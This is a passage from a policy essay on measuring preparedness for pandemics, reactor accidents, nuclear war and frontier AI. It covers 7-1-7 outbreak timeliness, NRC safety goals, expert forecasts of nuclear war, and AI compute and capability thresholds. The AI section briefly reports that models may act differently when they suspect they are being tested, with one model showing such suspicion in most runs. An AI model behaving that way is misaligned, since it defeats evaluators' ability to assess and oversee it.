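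| Limit met | Five countries, 2018–22 | Liberia, January 2024 to June 2025 | Thailand, January 2024 to June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 22 of 41 (54%) | 97 of 134 (72%) | 1,109 of 1,299 (85%) |
| Notification | 29 of 41 (71%) | 131 of 134 (98%) | 903 of 1,241 (73%) |
| Response | 20 of 41 (49%) | 79 of 134 (59%) | 718 of 860 (83%) |
| All three | 11 of 41 (27%) | 58 of 134 (43%) | 410 of 827 (50%) |

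These results can't be used to rank the countries. Officials in the first study picked events that represented their main risks and had usable data, and two-thirds of Thailand's events were single cases. Thailand also had complete dates for only 827 of its 1,435 events, so its true result could be anywhere from 29%, if all the others missed the target, to 71%, if they all met it. The events with incomplete dates may well have gone worse than average, since outbreaks in hotels had the poorest records and some of the slowest responses.

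Public health events allow preparedness to be measured far more often than pandemics do. Liberia had 138 such events in 18 months, more than seven a month. Responding to each one depended on clinics, couriers, laboratories and reporting lines that the country would also need against a dangerous new virus. Officials can also see where delays arise. In Liberia, the causes included shortages of fuel, working motorbikes and laboratory chemicals, which a finance minister can help fix.

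An adviser would have to be careful with trends, because they can reflect changes in the mix of diseases as well as in performance. Liberia met the full target in 41%, 36% and 50% of outbreaks in three successive half-years, but 50 of the 60 outbreaks in the last period were mpox, for which it met the target more often than for other diseases. If its rates for mpox and for other diseases had each stayed at their 18-month average, the larger share of mpox alone would have raised the overall result from about 40% in 2024 to 47% in early 2025. The actual rise was from 38% to 50%, so more than half of it may reflect the change in diseases.

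Better records can also distort a trend. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* reports that South Sudan had complete dates for only two of the nine earlier outbreaks to which officials applied the target, compared with seven of nine after it adopted 7-1-7. Outbreaks that nobody notices are not counted, so a country that improves its surveillance might find more slow-burning outbreaks and score worse.

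The officials who record the dates also have an interest in the result. Thailand asks senior specialists to check at least a quarter of its events, and an independent adviser could do something similar. The definitions also need to be standardized. *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) assessed 83 outbreaks in the WHO's African Region. It found that 40% met a three-day limit for detection and 59% met a two-day limit for starting the response, but these figures can't be compared with 7-1-7 results because the time limits differ. The data came from governments and were not independently audited.

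More countries are adopting the 7-1-7 target, and the WHO has included it in its current programme of work. The UK's 2026 pandemic strategy does not include it, although British outbreaks could supply the data needed to measure performance against it.

The target is also modest for a fast-spreading disease. A country can meet every limit and still take 15 days to complete the early response. If cases double every three days, there will be 32 times as many by then. A good 7-1-7 result would show that a country detects, reports and responds to outbreaks promptly, but it would show little about whether hospitals could cope with a pandemic.

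### A hundred days to a vaccine

The UK launched the 100 Days Mission in 2021, when it chaired the G7 group of rich democracies. Its goal is that, within 100 days of the declaration of a pandemic threat, the world should have accurate rapid tests, a first set of treatments and a vaccine ready for production at scale. The UK authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine 307 days after the WHO declared an international emergency, 207 days longer than the mission's target.

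This gap is as clear a measure as an excess over a carbon budget, but nobody can measure it until a pandemic has begun. Between pandemics, the mission's secretariat and the research group Impact Global Health publish a yearly scorecard for 13 pathogens. It covers research funding, approved products, candidates in human trials, and aids to development such as agreed product specifications, but includes no estimate of how many days a vaccine would take.

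The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concludes that the mission's target is "not yet achievable in many areas". In the 2024 financial year, research funding fell by 18% for COVID-19 and by 29% for the other pathogens on the scorecard, excluding two that are new to it. The US government was the largest funder for ten of the 13 pathogens.

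The gaps differ greatly between diseases. For H5N1 bird flu, regulators somewhere in the world have approved 18 vaccines, but the secretariat found no approved treatment and none in human trials. For Hantaan virus, which rodents carry, it found no approved test, treatment or vaccine, and no candidates in human trials. Of the vaccines and treatments for all 13 pathogens, only a children's vaccine against mpox moved from the second to the third phase of trials.

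An adviser could use this list to name a missing product and ask who will pay for it. The totals are less reliable. Recorded funding for chikungunya fell by 81%, partly because of a change in who answered the survey. The pipeline also shrank after researchers removed candidates that had been inactive for three years. The funding data came out more than a year late, so the January 2026 scorecard did not include the large American cuts of 2025.

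Funding is an input, and a country could spend more for years without getting a vaccine any sooner. A timed exercise would be closer to the real target. Laboratories could receive an unfamiliar virus, and the adviser could report how many days they took to produce a working test.

The secretariat will close in March 2027. In January 2026 it had not yet found a long-term host for the scorecard, and it noted that many other bodies that monitor preparedness are due to end between 2026 and 2028. If nobody takes over the scorecard, an adviser would lose the year-to-year comparison just as the effects of the 2025 cuts appeared in the data. No law protects the scorecard in the way that the Climate Change Act protects the UK's emissions figures. A government could keep its own version, as Rwanda has done by adapting the scorecard for its national pandemic plan.

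### Stockpiles and Exercise Pegasus

The UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), published in March, runs to 2030. It refers to targets for stockpiles of protective equipment and medicines but prints none of the volumes. Its detailed commitments cover England, and an outsider can check only some of them:

| Subject | Published commitment | Could the government visibly miss it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
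| Protective equipment | Help meet stockpile targets | No, because the strategy omits the volumes |
| Distribution of that equipment | Review and test plans at least once a year | Yes |
| Emergency powers | Complete a draft bill by March 2027 | Yes |
| Adult social care | Write a pandemic action plan by 2027 | Yes |
| Detecting unknown pathogens | Expand a programme from 10 to "up to 30" hospital trusts | Barely, because there is no minimum |
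| Testing the whole population | Speed up the roll-out by "several weeks" | No, because there is no starting figure |
| Fitting respirators to staff | Explore ways to improve testing rates | No |

Most of the commitments that outsiders can check are process standards, so the government could produce the bill and the action plan on time and still have too few respirators.

The government may have good reasons to keep exact volumes secret, since suppliers could raise their prices if they knew how much it needed to buy. But it could publish how many weeks the stock would last in its worst-case scenario, a respiratory pandemic in which half the population falls ill, 1.34 million people need hospital treatment and 840,000 die. Ministers would also find it harder to improve a figure in weeks by quietly lowering the target volume, although they could still choose a milder scenario.

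A full warehouse can give a misleading picture of preparedness because stock expires, masks may not fit the people who need them, and a disease that spreads by touch calls for different equipment from one that spreads through the air. To reduce waste, the government is sending some stock to the NHS for everyday use and replacing it.

Exercise Pegasus tested more of the system at once. Thousands of people from every region and nation of the UK took part in this simulated pandemic, with no immediate access to vaccines or treatments. According to the UK government, early findings include gaps in the capacity to fit respirators to staff, unclear infection control guidance for social care, and unclear decision-making roles, especially for local bodies. The findings also show that the country needs to be able to develop tests for more families of pathogens.

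The exercise produced these useful findings without a real outbreak. But the strategy doesn't set a pass mark for it. Officials could set one, as the Bank of England does for its stress tests. For example, they could require that 90% of hospitals receive respirators within three days. The next exercise could then measure the same thing, even with a different disease.

The strategy promised a full report on Pegasus by winter 2026. Publication matters because the government did not release its report on Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 influenza exercise, until October 2020, seven months after the first COVID-19 lockdown began.

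### An adviser's yearly statement

Suppose the UK had a statutory adviser like the one the Covid-19 Inquiry proposed, and ministers had adopted three targets. Its yearly statement might contain the following figures, all of them invented:

| Measure | Target | Last year | This year | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outbreaks that met the full 7-1-7 target | 80% | 57% | 60% (150 of 250) | 50 outbreaks |
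| Tests, treatments and vaccines for 13 pathogens that are approved or in late-stage development | 39 | 24 | 25 | 14 products |
| Supply of in-date respirators in the worst-case scenario | 15 weeks | 12 weeks | 11 weeks | 4 weeks |

The adviser would have to say that the first result might not be a real improvement, because with 250 outbreaks, chance alone could move the percentage by about six points either way. But the adviser could also report that 60 of the 100 outbreaks that missed the target had waited for laboratory results, and recommend that laboratories open at weekends from June. A minister who refused the recommendation would have to suggest another way to remove the delay.

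The UK cannot fill the second gap alone. A minister might reasonably explain that other countries are developing eight of the 14 missing products. The adviser could ask which countries and which products, then check a year later whether the work had continued.

The minister might say that 11 weeks of respirators is enough because a British factory has a contract to start deliveries in week eight. This is a good explanation if it is true, and the adviser could check it by reading the contract and asking the factory to show in an exercise that it can start on time.

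Comply or explain works in this example because each target defines what the minister has to explain. But the three shortfalls are measured in different units, so they can't be added together. A minister who bought four weeks' worth of respirators while laboratories got slower could claim that the country was better prepared overall, and the adviser could not use the figures alone to disprove it. Combining them into a single score would require someone to decide how much weight to give respirators, laboratories and vaccines.

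### What these measures miss

A government could meet all three targets and still act too late. The Covid-19 Inquiry reported in November 2025 that, according to modelling, locking down one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. An adviser can check whether ministers have agreed in advance who will decide and what evidence they will need. The government says it will consider a clear protocol for such decisions, although a prime minister might not follow it.

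Public trust may matter as much as equipment. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared 177 countries and found lower infection rates where people had more trust in their government and in each other, but no such link with preparedness indices. The UK's strategy describes trust as critical but doesn't set a measure for it. Annual surveys could measure it, though if trust became an official target, ministers might be tempted to hold back bad news, an example of Goodhart's law.

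Ordinary outbreaks are a fair test of the system for natural diseases, but good results against measles and mpox would be weak evidence that it could handle an engineered pathogen. An attacker could choose a pathogen that existing tests don't detect and release it in several cities at once. The 100 Days scorecard is also a weak guide, because it tracks known viruses. Developing vaccines for unfamiliar viruses faster would help against an attack but would not prevent one.

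None of the three targets covers prevention. The 7-1-7 clock starts when an outbreak emerges, and the other two targets concern supplies for fighting an outbreak. To cover accidents, an adviser could report how many high-security laboratories had passed an inspection, or how often staff were exposed to dangerous pathogens. A rise in reported exposures could mean either worse safety or more honest reporting.

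When the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat tried to map Africa's laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens, it found that no global system tracks such laboratories and no universal standards govern them. It counted two in operation and a third under construction, and treated them as part of the continent's capacity to respond. Each new laboratory increases capacity by this measure, but it is also another place where an accident could start an outbreak.

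## Nuclear reactors and nuclear war

Accidents that damage a reactor's core are much rarer than outbreaks of disease, so nobody can judge a nuclear regulator by the number of accidents last year. The US has nevertheless had numerical risk targets for reactors since 1986, because engineers can calculate how a reactor might fail. No government has published a similar target for nuclear war, which could kill far more people.

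### The US safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors, and a statutory body of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, advises it. In May 1979, weeks after part of a core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the committee recommended that the NRC consider numerical safety goals. The committee had no existing goals to work from, so it drafted a trial set the next year. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces how the NRC came to adopt a version of them as official policy in 1986.

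The policy has two numerical objectives:

- For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Industry guidance for new designs translates these into annual risks of 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000. Nobody can observe risks that small, and calculating them means tracing radiation from the reactor to the people living nearby. EPRI, a research institute funded by electricity companies, explains that two simpler measures are usually used instead. The NRC's benchmark for core damage is one event per 10,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is a reactor-year). Its guideline for a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes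 before people nearby can leave, is one per 100,000 reactor-years.

The NRC also proposed a limit of 1 in a million on the chance of a "large release", but never managed to define the term. In 1993 its staff concluded that any definition would make this limit far stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent, and the NRC gave up.

A plant does not lose its licence for missing these numbers. Travers (2001) writes in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the policy is "not a regulation" but influences the NRC's decisions, mainly about improvements to existing plants. If a change would cut a plant's core damage frequency by at least 1 in 10,000 a year, the NRC treats the benefit as clearly substantial and then considers the cost.

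The 1986 policy was unchanged as of August 2025, but the rules around it are under review. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months and to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk of cancer. If the NRC dropped that assumption, the calculated cancer risk from nuclear plants would fall without any change to the plants.

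### How the calculation works

Engineers use a method called probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and work out which safeguards would have to fail before the core was damaged. They then add up the results:

core damage frequency = sum over all sequences of (frequency of the starting event × probability that the safeguards fail)

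Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 20 years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails 1 time in 50, and workers fail to restore power in time 1 time in 10. If these failures are independent, the frequency of this sequence is 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 500,000 a year. Engineers repeat this for every other sequence they can think of. If the total is 1 in 10,000 a year and the containment building fails early in a tenth of these accidents, the frequency of a large early release is 1 in 100,000 a year.

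The estimate depends heavily on assuming that the generators fail independently. If there is also a 1 in 500 chance that something disables both at once, the sequence becomes six times as likely, at about 1 in 83,000 a year. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators, and three reactor cores melted.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaign group, points to two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. In the original calculations, an accident at Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, it was only twice as likely. As with the Dutch dikes, much of an apparent improvement in safety can come from changes in the model.

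The NRC's advisory committee acknowledged in 1987 that nobody could calculate risk precisely, but it thought the regulator and the industry would make more consistent decisions with the goals than without them. The committee also noted that the calculations mostly reflected a plant's design, and recommended a separate objective for how well people ran the plant. The NRC agreed that running a plant well was vital but did not think it could quantify this in the same way.

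### Checking the benchmark against the record

About 400 power reactors operate worldwide. If each had a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, there would be an average of 0.04 accidents a year, or one every 25 years.

The world's power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 reactor-years, so the benchmark implies about two accidents so far. Three major accidents have occurred, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

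| Basis | Number in 20,000 reactor-years | Frequency per reactor-year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | 2 expected | 1 in 10,000 |
| Major accidents | 3 | About 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors damaged in them | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |

If the true frequency were 1 in 10,000, there would be about a 32% chance of three or more accidents by now. Three accidents are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any frequency from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 32,000. The record rules out a frequency of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million for the fleet as a whole, but it cannot show whether the fleet meets the benchmark. Counting the partial meltdowns in some early reactors would raise the estimated frequency. The fleet has also included very different designs, and Chernobyl's was unlike any American power plant's.

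The record shows much less about a single plant. A plant that exactly met the benchmark would have a 0.6% chance of core damage over 60 years. A plant ten times as dangerous would have a 5.8% chance, so about 94% of such plants would finish their working lives without core damage. By the rule of three, a single plant would need to run for about 30,000 years without core damage to show that it met the benchmark. Inspectors can learn more from how often the plant's pumps and generators fail in tests.

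A plant can also cause a disaster while meeting both health objectives. The Fukushima accident forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, although radiation caused few if any prompt deaths. The American goals set no limit on land contamination. In 2012 most of the advisory committee supported exploring broader changes to how the NRC treats economic damage, but the NRC chose only to update its guidance on costs and benefits. It argued that economic consequences were not equivalent to public health and safety. The committee could not overrule this decision, but its advice and the NRC's reasons are public.

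### Putting a number on nuclear war

Congress commissioned a study of whether risk analysis could be usefully applied to nuclear war. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), reviewed nine methods, including game theory and the kind of analysis engineers use for reactors. It identified seven types of scenario that could lead to nuclear war, such as an accident, an unauthorised launch or the escalation of a smaller conflict. The study's remit did not include estimating the probability of nuclear war, and the committee doubted how useful an overall estimate would be for policy. It saw more promise in narrower questions, such as how often a sensor at a border crossing would detect radioactive material.

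*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute that included 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The researchers also surveyed 401 members of the public and compiled earlier surveys. The table gives median answers, with the range of the middle half of responses in brackets where available.

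| Who answered | Event | Probability | Approximate annual rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 79 security specialists, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% (1–18.5%) | 0.2% |
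| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | Same | 1% (0.15–2.3%) | 0.05% |
| 401 members of the public, 2024 | Same | 10% (1–35%) | 0.5% |

In a book edited by James Scouras, Martin Hellman uses a simplified risk assessment to put the chance that nuclear deterrence fails at roughly 1% a year, which would come to about 19% over 21 years. He argues that an estimate can be useful even if it could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. That is fair for deciding whether the danger deserves attention, but such an estimate would be useless for telling Parliament whether the risk had fallen since last year.

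### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions, since one nuclear explosion in a battle is much more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. But the experts in the 2024 survey answered the same question, and a quarter gave 1% or less while another quarter gave 18.5% or more. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* describes estimates of the likelihood as largely intuitive and ranging from zero to certainty.

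Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there is no useful base rate. The median forecast in the 2005 survey was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but this does little to discredit the forecast, which implied an 80% chance of that outcome.

War also depends on the choices of leaders, who react to what they think their opponents will do. Hellman points out that crises vary in severity and are often hard to rank by danger, whereas a cooling pump usually either works or fails. The weapons themselves are easier to analyse. The US requires that if the explosive in a warhead goes off accidentally at one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than 4 pounds of TNT not exceed one in a million. This risk target resembles those for reactors, but it does not cover a president's decision to launch.

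The probability can also change within days. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and one in two. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), the hawks among his advisers preferred whatever was most likely to get the missiles out of Cuba, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves wanted to minimise the risk of nuclear catastrophe. A calculation could not have settled their disagreement, because doing nothing might also have made a later war more likely.

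In the 2024 survey, the median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. Someone whose overall estimate was 5% would then put the risk at 10% with an invasion and about 3.3% without one. An adviser's annual estimate might therefore rise or fall sharply for reasons that had nothing to do with British policy.

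Respondents could still compare policies. The median expert thought a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis would cut the risk by 25%, and that reviews by each nuclear-armed state of how to prevent accidental or mistaken use would cut it by 20%. Together with four other policies, these would cut it by about half. These are opinions about policies nobody has tested on this scale, but an adviser could at least check whether governments had carried them out.

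### Measures that could stand in for the risk

If the probability of war cannot be the anchor, an adviser could try something easier to observe.

| Measure | Can outsiders check it? | Would an improvement clearly lower the risk? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warhead ceilings | Partly, and less well without inspections | Disputed |
| Alert and launch procedures | Rarely | Probably for war by mistake, but critics fear new dangers in a crisis |
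| Recorded false alarms | Only if governments disclose them | No, because fewer reports could mean more secrecy |
| Security of nuclear material | Partly | Yes for theft, but it has little to do with war between states |
| Doomsday Clock | Anyone can read it, but nobody can reproduce the result | No, because it records a judgement |

New START, a 2010 treaty, was the closest nuclear equivalent to a carbon budget. It limited the US and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers each, and let each country inspect the other's forces. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a binding replacement. Silos and submarines can still be counted from satellite images, but the images don't show how many warheads are inside a missile. The limits also did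 not cover stored warheads, short-range weapons or any other country's arsenal.

Slower launch procedures would give leaders more time to discover that a warning was false, but outsiders can rarely verify that a country is following them. In 1994 the US and Russia agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other, although either could have reversed this within minutes and the other would not have known. Some defenders of high alert also worry that if both sides stood down, a crisis could start a race to get missiles ready again, and the faster side might be tempted to strike.

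False alarms provide some of the best evidence of how a war could begin by mistake. In 1979 a training scenario appeared on American warning screens as a real attack, and in 1983 Soviet satellites mistook reflected sunlight for missiles. In 2018 officials in Hawaii wrongly announced an incoming missile. According to the National Academies, the United States responded calmly because other sensors showed no attack, staff immediately admitted the error, and officials did not expect North Korea to attack. They suggest that the same mistake in North Korea could have been far more dangerous. A count of false alarms would therefore miss much of what makes them dangerous, including whether they came during a crisis.

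The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped develop the Global Health Security Index, also scores countries on how well they protect material that could be used in a bomb. Its most useful figure may be the number of countries with at least a kilogram of such material, which fell from 32 in 2012 to 22 in 2023. Each country that gives up its stock is one fewer place for terrorists to steal from. The score shares a weakness with the health index, because a country can have good regulations and still have inattentive guards.

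The Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets, attracts far more publicity. It stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis and moved to 85 seconds in January 2026. It now also reflects climate change, biological threats and AI, so a minister could not tell from the time alone what had gone wrong or how to fix it.

### Would fewer warheads make war less likely?

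Supporters of arms control argue that limits and inspections make each side's forces more predictable and reduce the fear that drives an arms race. Smaller arsenals also leave fewer weapons that could be stolen, launched by mistake or involved in an accident. The National Academies credit agreements since the 1970s with reducing hostility between Washington and Moscow, but also report critics' complaint that some supporters wanted agreements for their own sake.

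Those who put deterrence first think nuclear cuts could make war more likely if an enemy came to believe it could win. The congressional Strategic Posture Commission warned in 2023 that the US would soon face two nuclear peers, Russia and China, and was not prepared for this. Amato (2025) argues in *A “One-War” Warfighting Construct No Longer Applies to U.S. Nuclear Strategy* that American forces should be large enough to deter both and, if deterrence fails, to fight both, even at the same time. Peters (2024) argues in *A Nuclear Posture Review for the Next Administration* that failing to deter them would make nuclear weapons more tempting to use. On this view, a ceiling designed for two countries could leave the US too weak in a three-way competition.

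The absence of nuclear war since 1945 cannot settle the dispute, because deterrence, arms control or luck could explain it.

The type of weapon can matter as much as the number of warheads. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 warheads, and it takes two to destroy a missile in its silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker would have to use all 1,000 of its missiles to destroy 500 of the enemy's. If each carries ten, both sides have only 100 missiles, and an attacker could destroy all of the enemy's with 20 and keep 80. Both countries still have 1,000 warheads, but each has a much stronger reason to strike first. Putting missiles on submarines reduces that incentive because submarines are hard to find.

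An adviser who treated every cut in warheads as progress would therefore be taking a side in a real disagreement. The case for cuts is stronger when it rests on limiting the damage a war could do, because a country cannot fire weapons it does not have. But a few hundred warheads could kill tens of millions of people, so a modest reduction from New START levels would not remove that danger.

### Who would receive the advice

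The NRC's advisers report to a regulator that can order changes at a plant. An adviser on nuclear war would have no such regulator to report to, because the danger depends on several governments, most of which would ignore a British report.

The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) suggests that the president's National Security Advisor could bring together expertise from across government. The committee found that officials mostly relied on intelligence and leaders' judgement. Intelligence agencies assess foreign threats but do not usually analyse how enemies would respond to American actions, so they miss part of the risk.

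In the UK, an adviser would most obviously report to the prime minister, who alone can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons. The adviser could also report to Parliament on matters the government controls, such as the safety of its warheads, its communications with other nuclear powers, and its plans for a nuclear war elsewhere.

### Reporting a shortfall in secret

Security clearance would help an adviser find shortfalls but would not give it the right to publish them. The National Academies' committee had clearance up to "Secret" but did not receive the classified versions of key documents, including the National Defense Strategy and the Nuclear Posture Review. It warned that information critical to its findings might exist at higher classification levels.

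The government then restricted the committee's full report. The summary of the first public version, in 2023, said that few analyses considered the overall risk of nuclear war. The expanded 2024 version added that the US government could not analyse how its broader deterrence strategy could end in the use of nuclear weapons, and that officials wanted some of this work done outside the Defense Department. Readers of the first summary would not have known about these important shortfalls in the government's analysis.

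The UK has become more secretive about its arsenal. In 2021 the government raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads, abandoning a planned cut to 180, and stopped publishing the number available for use. An adviser with clearance could confirm that the total was below 260, but the public would have to trust the government.

An honest public explanation for refusing a recommendation could be dangerous. If a minister said the recommendation was impossible because submarines took too long to receive orders, an enemy would learn about a weakness. The government is also deliberately vague about when it would use nuclear weapons, because it believes uncertainty helps deterrence. A duty to explain every refusal in public could conflict with that policy.

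One compromise is to publish the adviser's verdict and keep the details in a secret annex. The adviser could state that the government had rejected a recommendation, confirm having seen the reasons, and say whether they were convincing. A parliamentary committee with security clearance could question ministers about the details. This would put some pressure on the government, though journalists and voters would have to trust the adviser's judgement without seeing the evidence.

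Some process standards would need much less secrecy. The National Academies found that senior American leaders took too little part in exercises involving nuclear weapons, which made confusion in a real crisis more likely. If the UK government agreed to hold such an exercise for ministers every year, an adviser could report a missed one without revealing the scenario or any military plans. Ministers would then have to explain why they had not practised, although attending every exercise would not show that they would make a good decision.

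## Thresholds and risk targets for AI

Engineers can estimate how often a reactor core will melt because they know the reactor's parts and how often each one fails. A large AI model has no comparable list of parts, and its developers train it on huge amounts of data and then test it to find out what it can do. An independent adviser could still measure several things in late 2026, including the computing power behind a model, its test results, the estimated chance that it will help cause a disaster, and whether companies report incidents and keep their promises. Lawmakers and developers already use most of these measures, mainly to decide what companies must do.

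### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and impose the heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer can work out the figure before training begins. For an ordinary language model it is roughly:

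*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold and below the American one. A company could reach 10^26 operations by running 25,000 chips for about 116 days, if each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second.

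A model's training compute is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, so it is a convenient way to decide which companies have duties. A developer that crosses the EU's compute threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The EU's lawmakers evidently did not think that compute measured danger, because they allowed the developer to argue that its model is harmless despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission to put a smaller model in the same class.

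One reason is that developers keep getting more out of each operation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that first took 10^26 operations to train would take only 10^25 about 27 months later, and could fall below the EU's threshold with the same abilities. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, or let a model reason for longer when people use it, which adds nothing to the training total. Safeguards don't affect the total either. A count of models above 10^26 would therefore mostly measure the size of the industry.

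Compute would be closer to a real target if governments agreed to cap it and inspectors tracked the chips, because an adviser could then report a breach. But if efficiency kept improving at the same rate, the cap would have to fall by nearly two-thirds every year to hold capabilities steady.

### Test results and safeguards

Leading AI developers publish frameworks that link what a model can do to the precautions they will take. A company first names a danger, such as a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, which is the level of ability that would worry it. The company then tests each new model, for example by comparing how well people complete a task with and without the model's help. If the model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security around the model's files.

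The table compares the frameworks of two large developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in the versions they published in April 2025 and February 2026.

| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, AI that improves itself | Biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, sabotage by AI |
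| Response to a dangerous capability | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development as well at "Critical" | Safeguards, with a public risk report every three to six months that explains why they are adequate |
| Room to depart from the plan | Can relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar ones, but must say so publicly | Treats many of its safety plans as public goals, which it grades itself on, and not as binding commitments |

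OpenAI's right to relax its safeguards resembles a "comply or explain" rule, except that OpenAI wrote the rule and would be the first to judge its own explanation.

Most of the thresholds are described in words, such as "meaningful" help to a novice, but OpenAI has one that includes a number. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Outsiders might notice that happening, although they could disagree about what counts as a generation.

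Anthropic first applied its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI followed two months later. Both acted as a precaution because they could not rule out that their models were over the threshold, though neither had shown that they were. That was a sensible way to use an uncertain test, but it means an adviser cannot infer from the adoption of safeguards how capable a model is or how far it is from the threshold.

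Tests can also stop being useful quickly. In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Two models could then differ greatly in ability and both score close to 100%, so an adviser who had planned to use the test for five years would have had useful results for little more than one.

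Tests of dangerous skills, like mathematics tests, become less useful as models improve. Once a model passes all of them, its developer can no longer use them to show that it is below a threshold, and has to argue that its safeguards are good enough. The 7-1-7 target for outbreaks does not have this problem because it is measured in days, which are a fixed unit. *Technical primer*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, warns that faster AI research could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities and assess risks. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute found such suspicion in most runs of one recent model.

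### A limit on the probability of harm

Regulators could instead set a risk target for AI, as the US did for reactors. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung examined the idea in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Under such a limit, a model might not be allowed to raise the annual chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people by more than, say, 1 in 10,000. They argued that this would give decisions a principled basis, because it concerns the harm people want to avoid. But they thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to base release decisions on directly. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They also thought regulators, not companies, should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

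American law has since adopted one part of a risk target, the severity of the harm. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reports that a confidential draft of Anthropic's proposals to Congress would let the government block a model only if it threatened harm on the same scale. Neither the law nor the draft specifies how likely the harm must be. SB 53 covers risks that are "foreseeable and material", and nobody has said whether a chance of 1 in 100 a year is material.

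Researchers have tried to estimate the missing probability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different cyber-attacks. Each model breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Experts, and language models standing in for experts, estimated how a given score on a hacking test would change these factors. The researchers then combined many random draws from these estimates to get a range of possible losses.

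A simplified version of the calculation is:

expected loss per year = *G* × *a* × *s* × *d*

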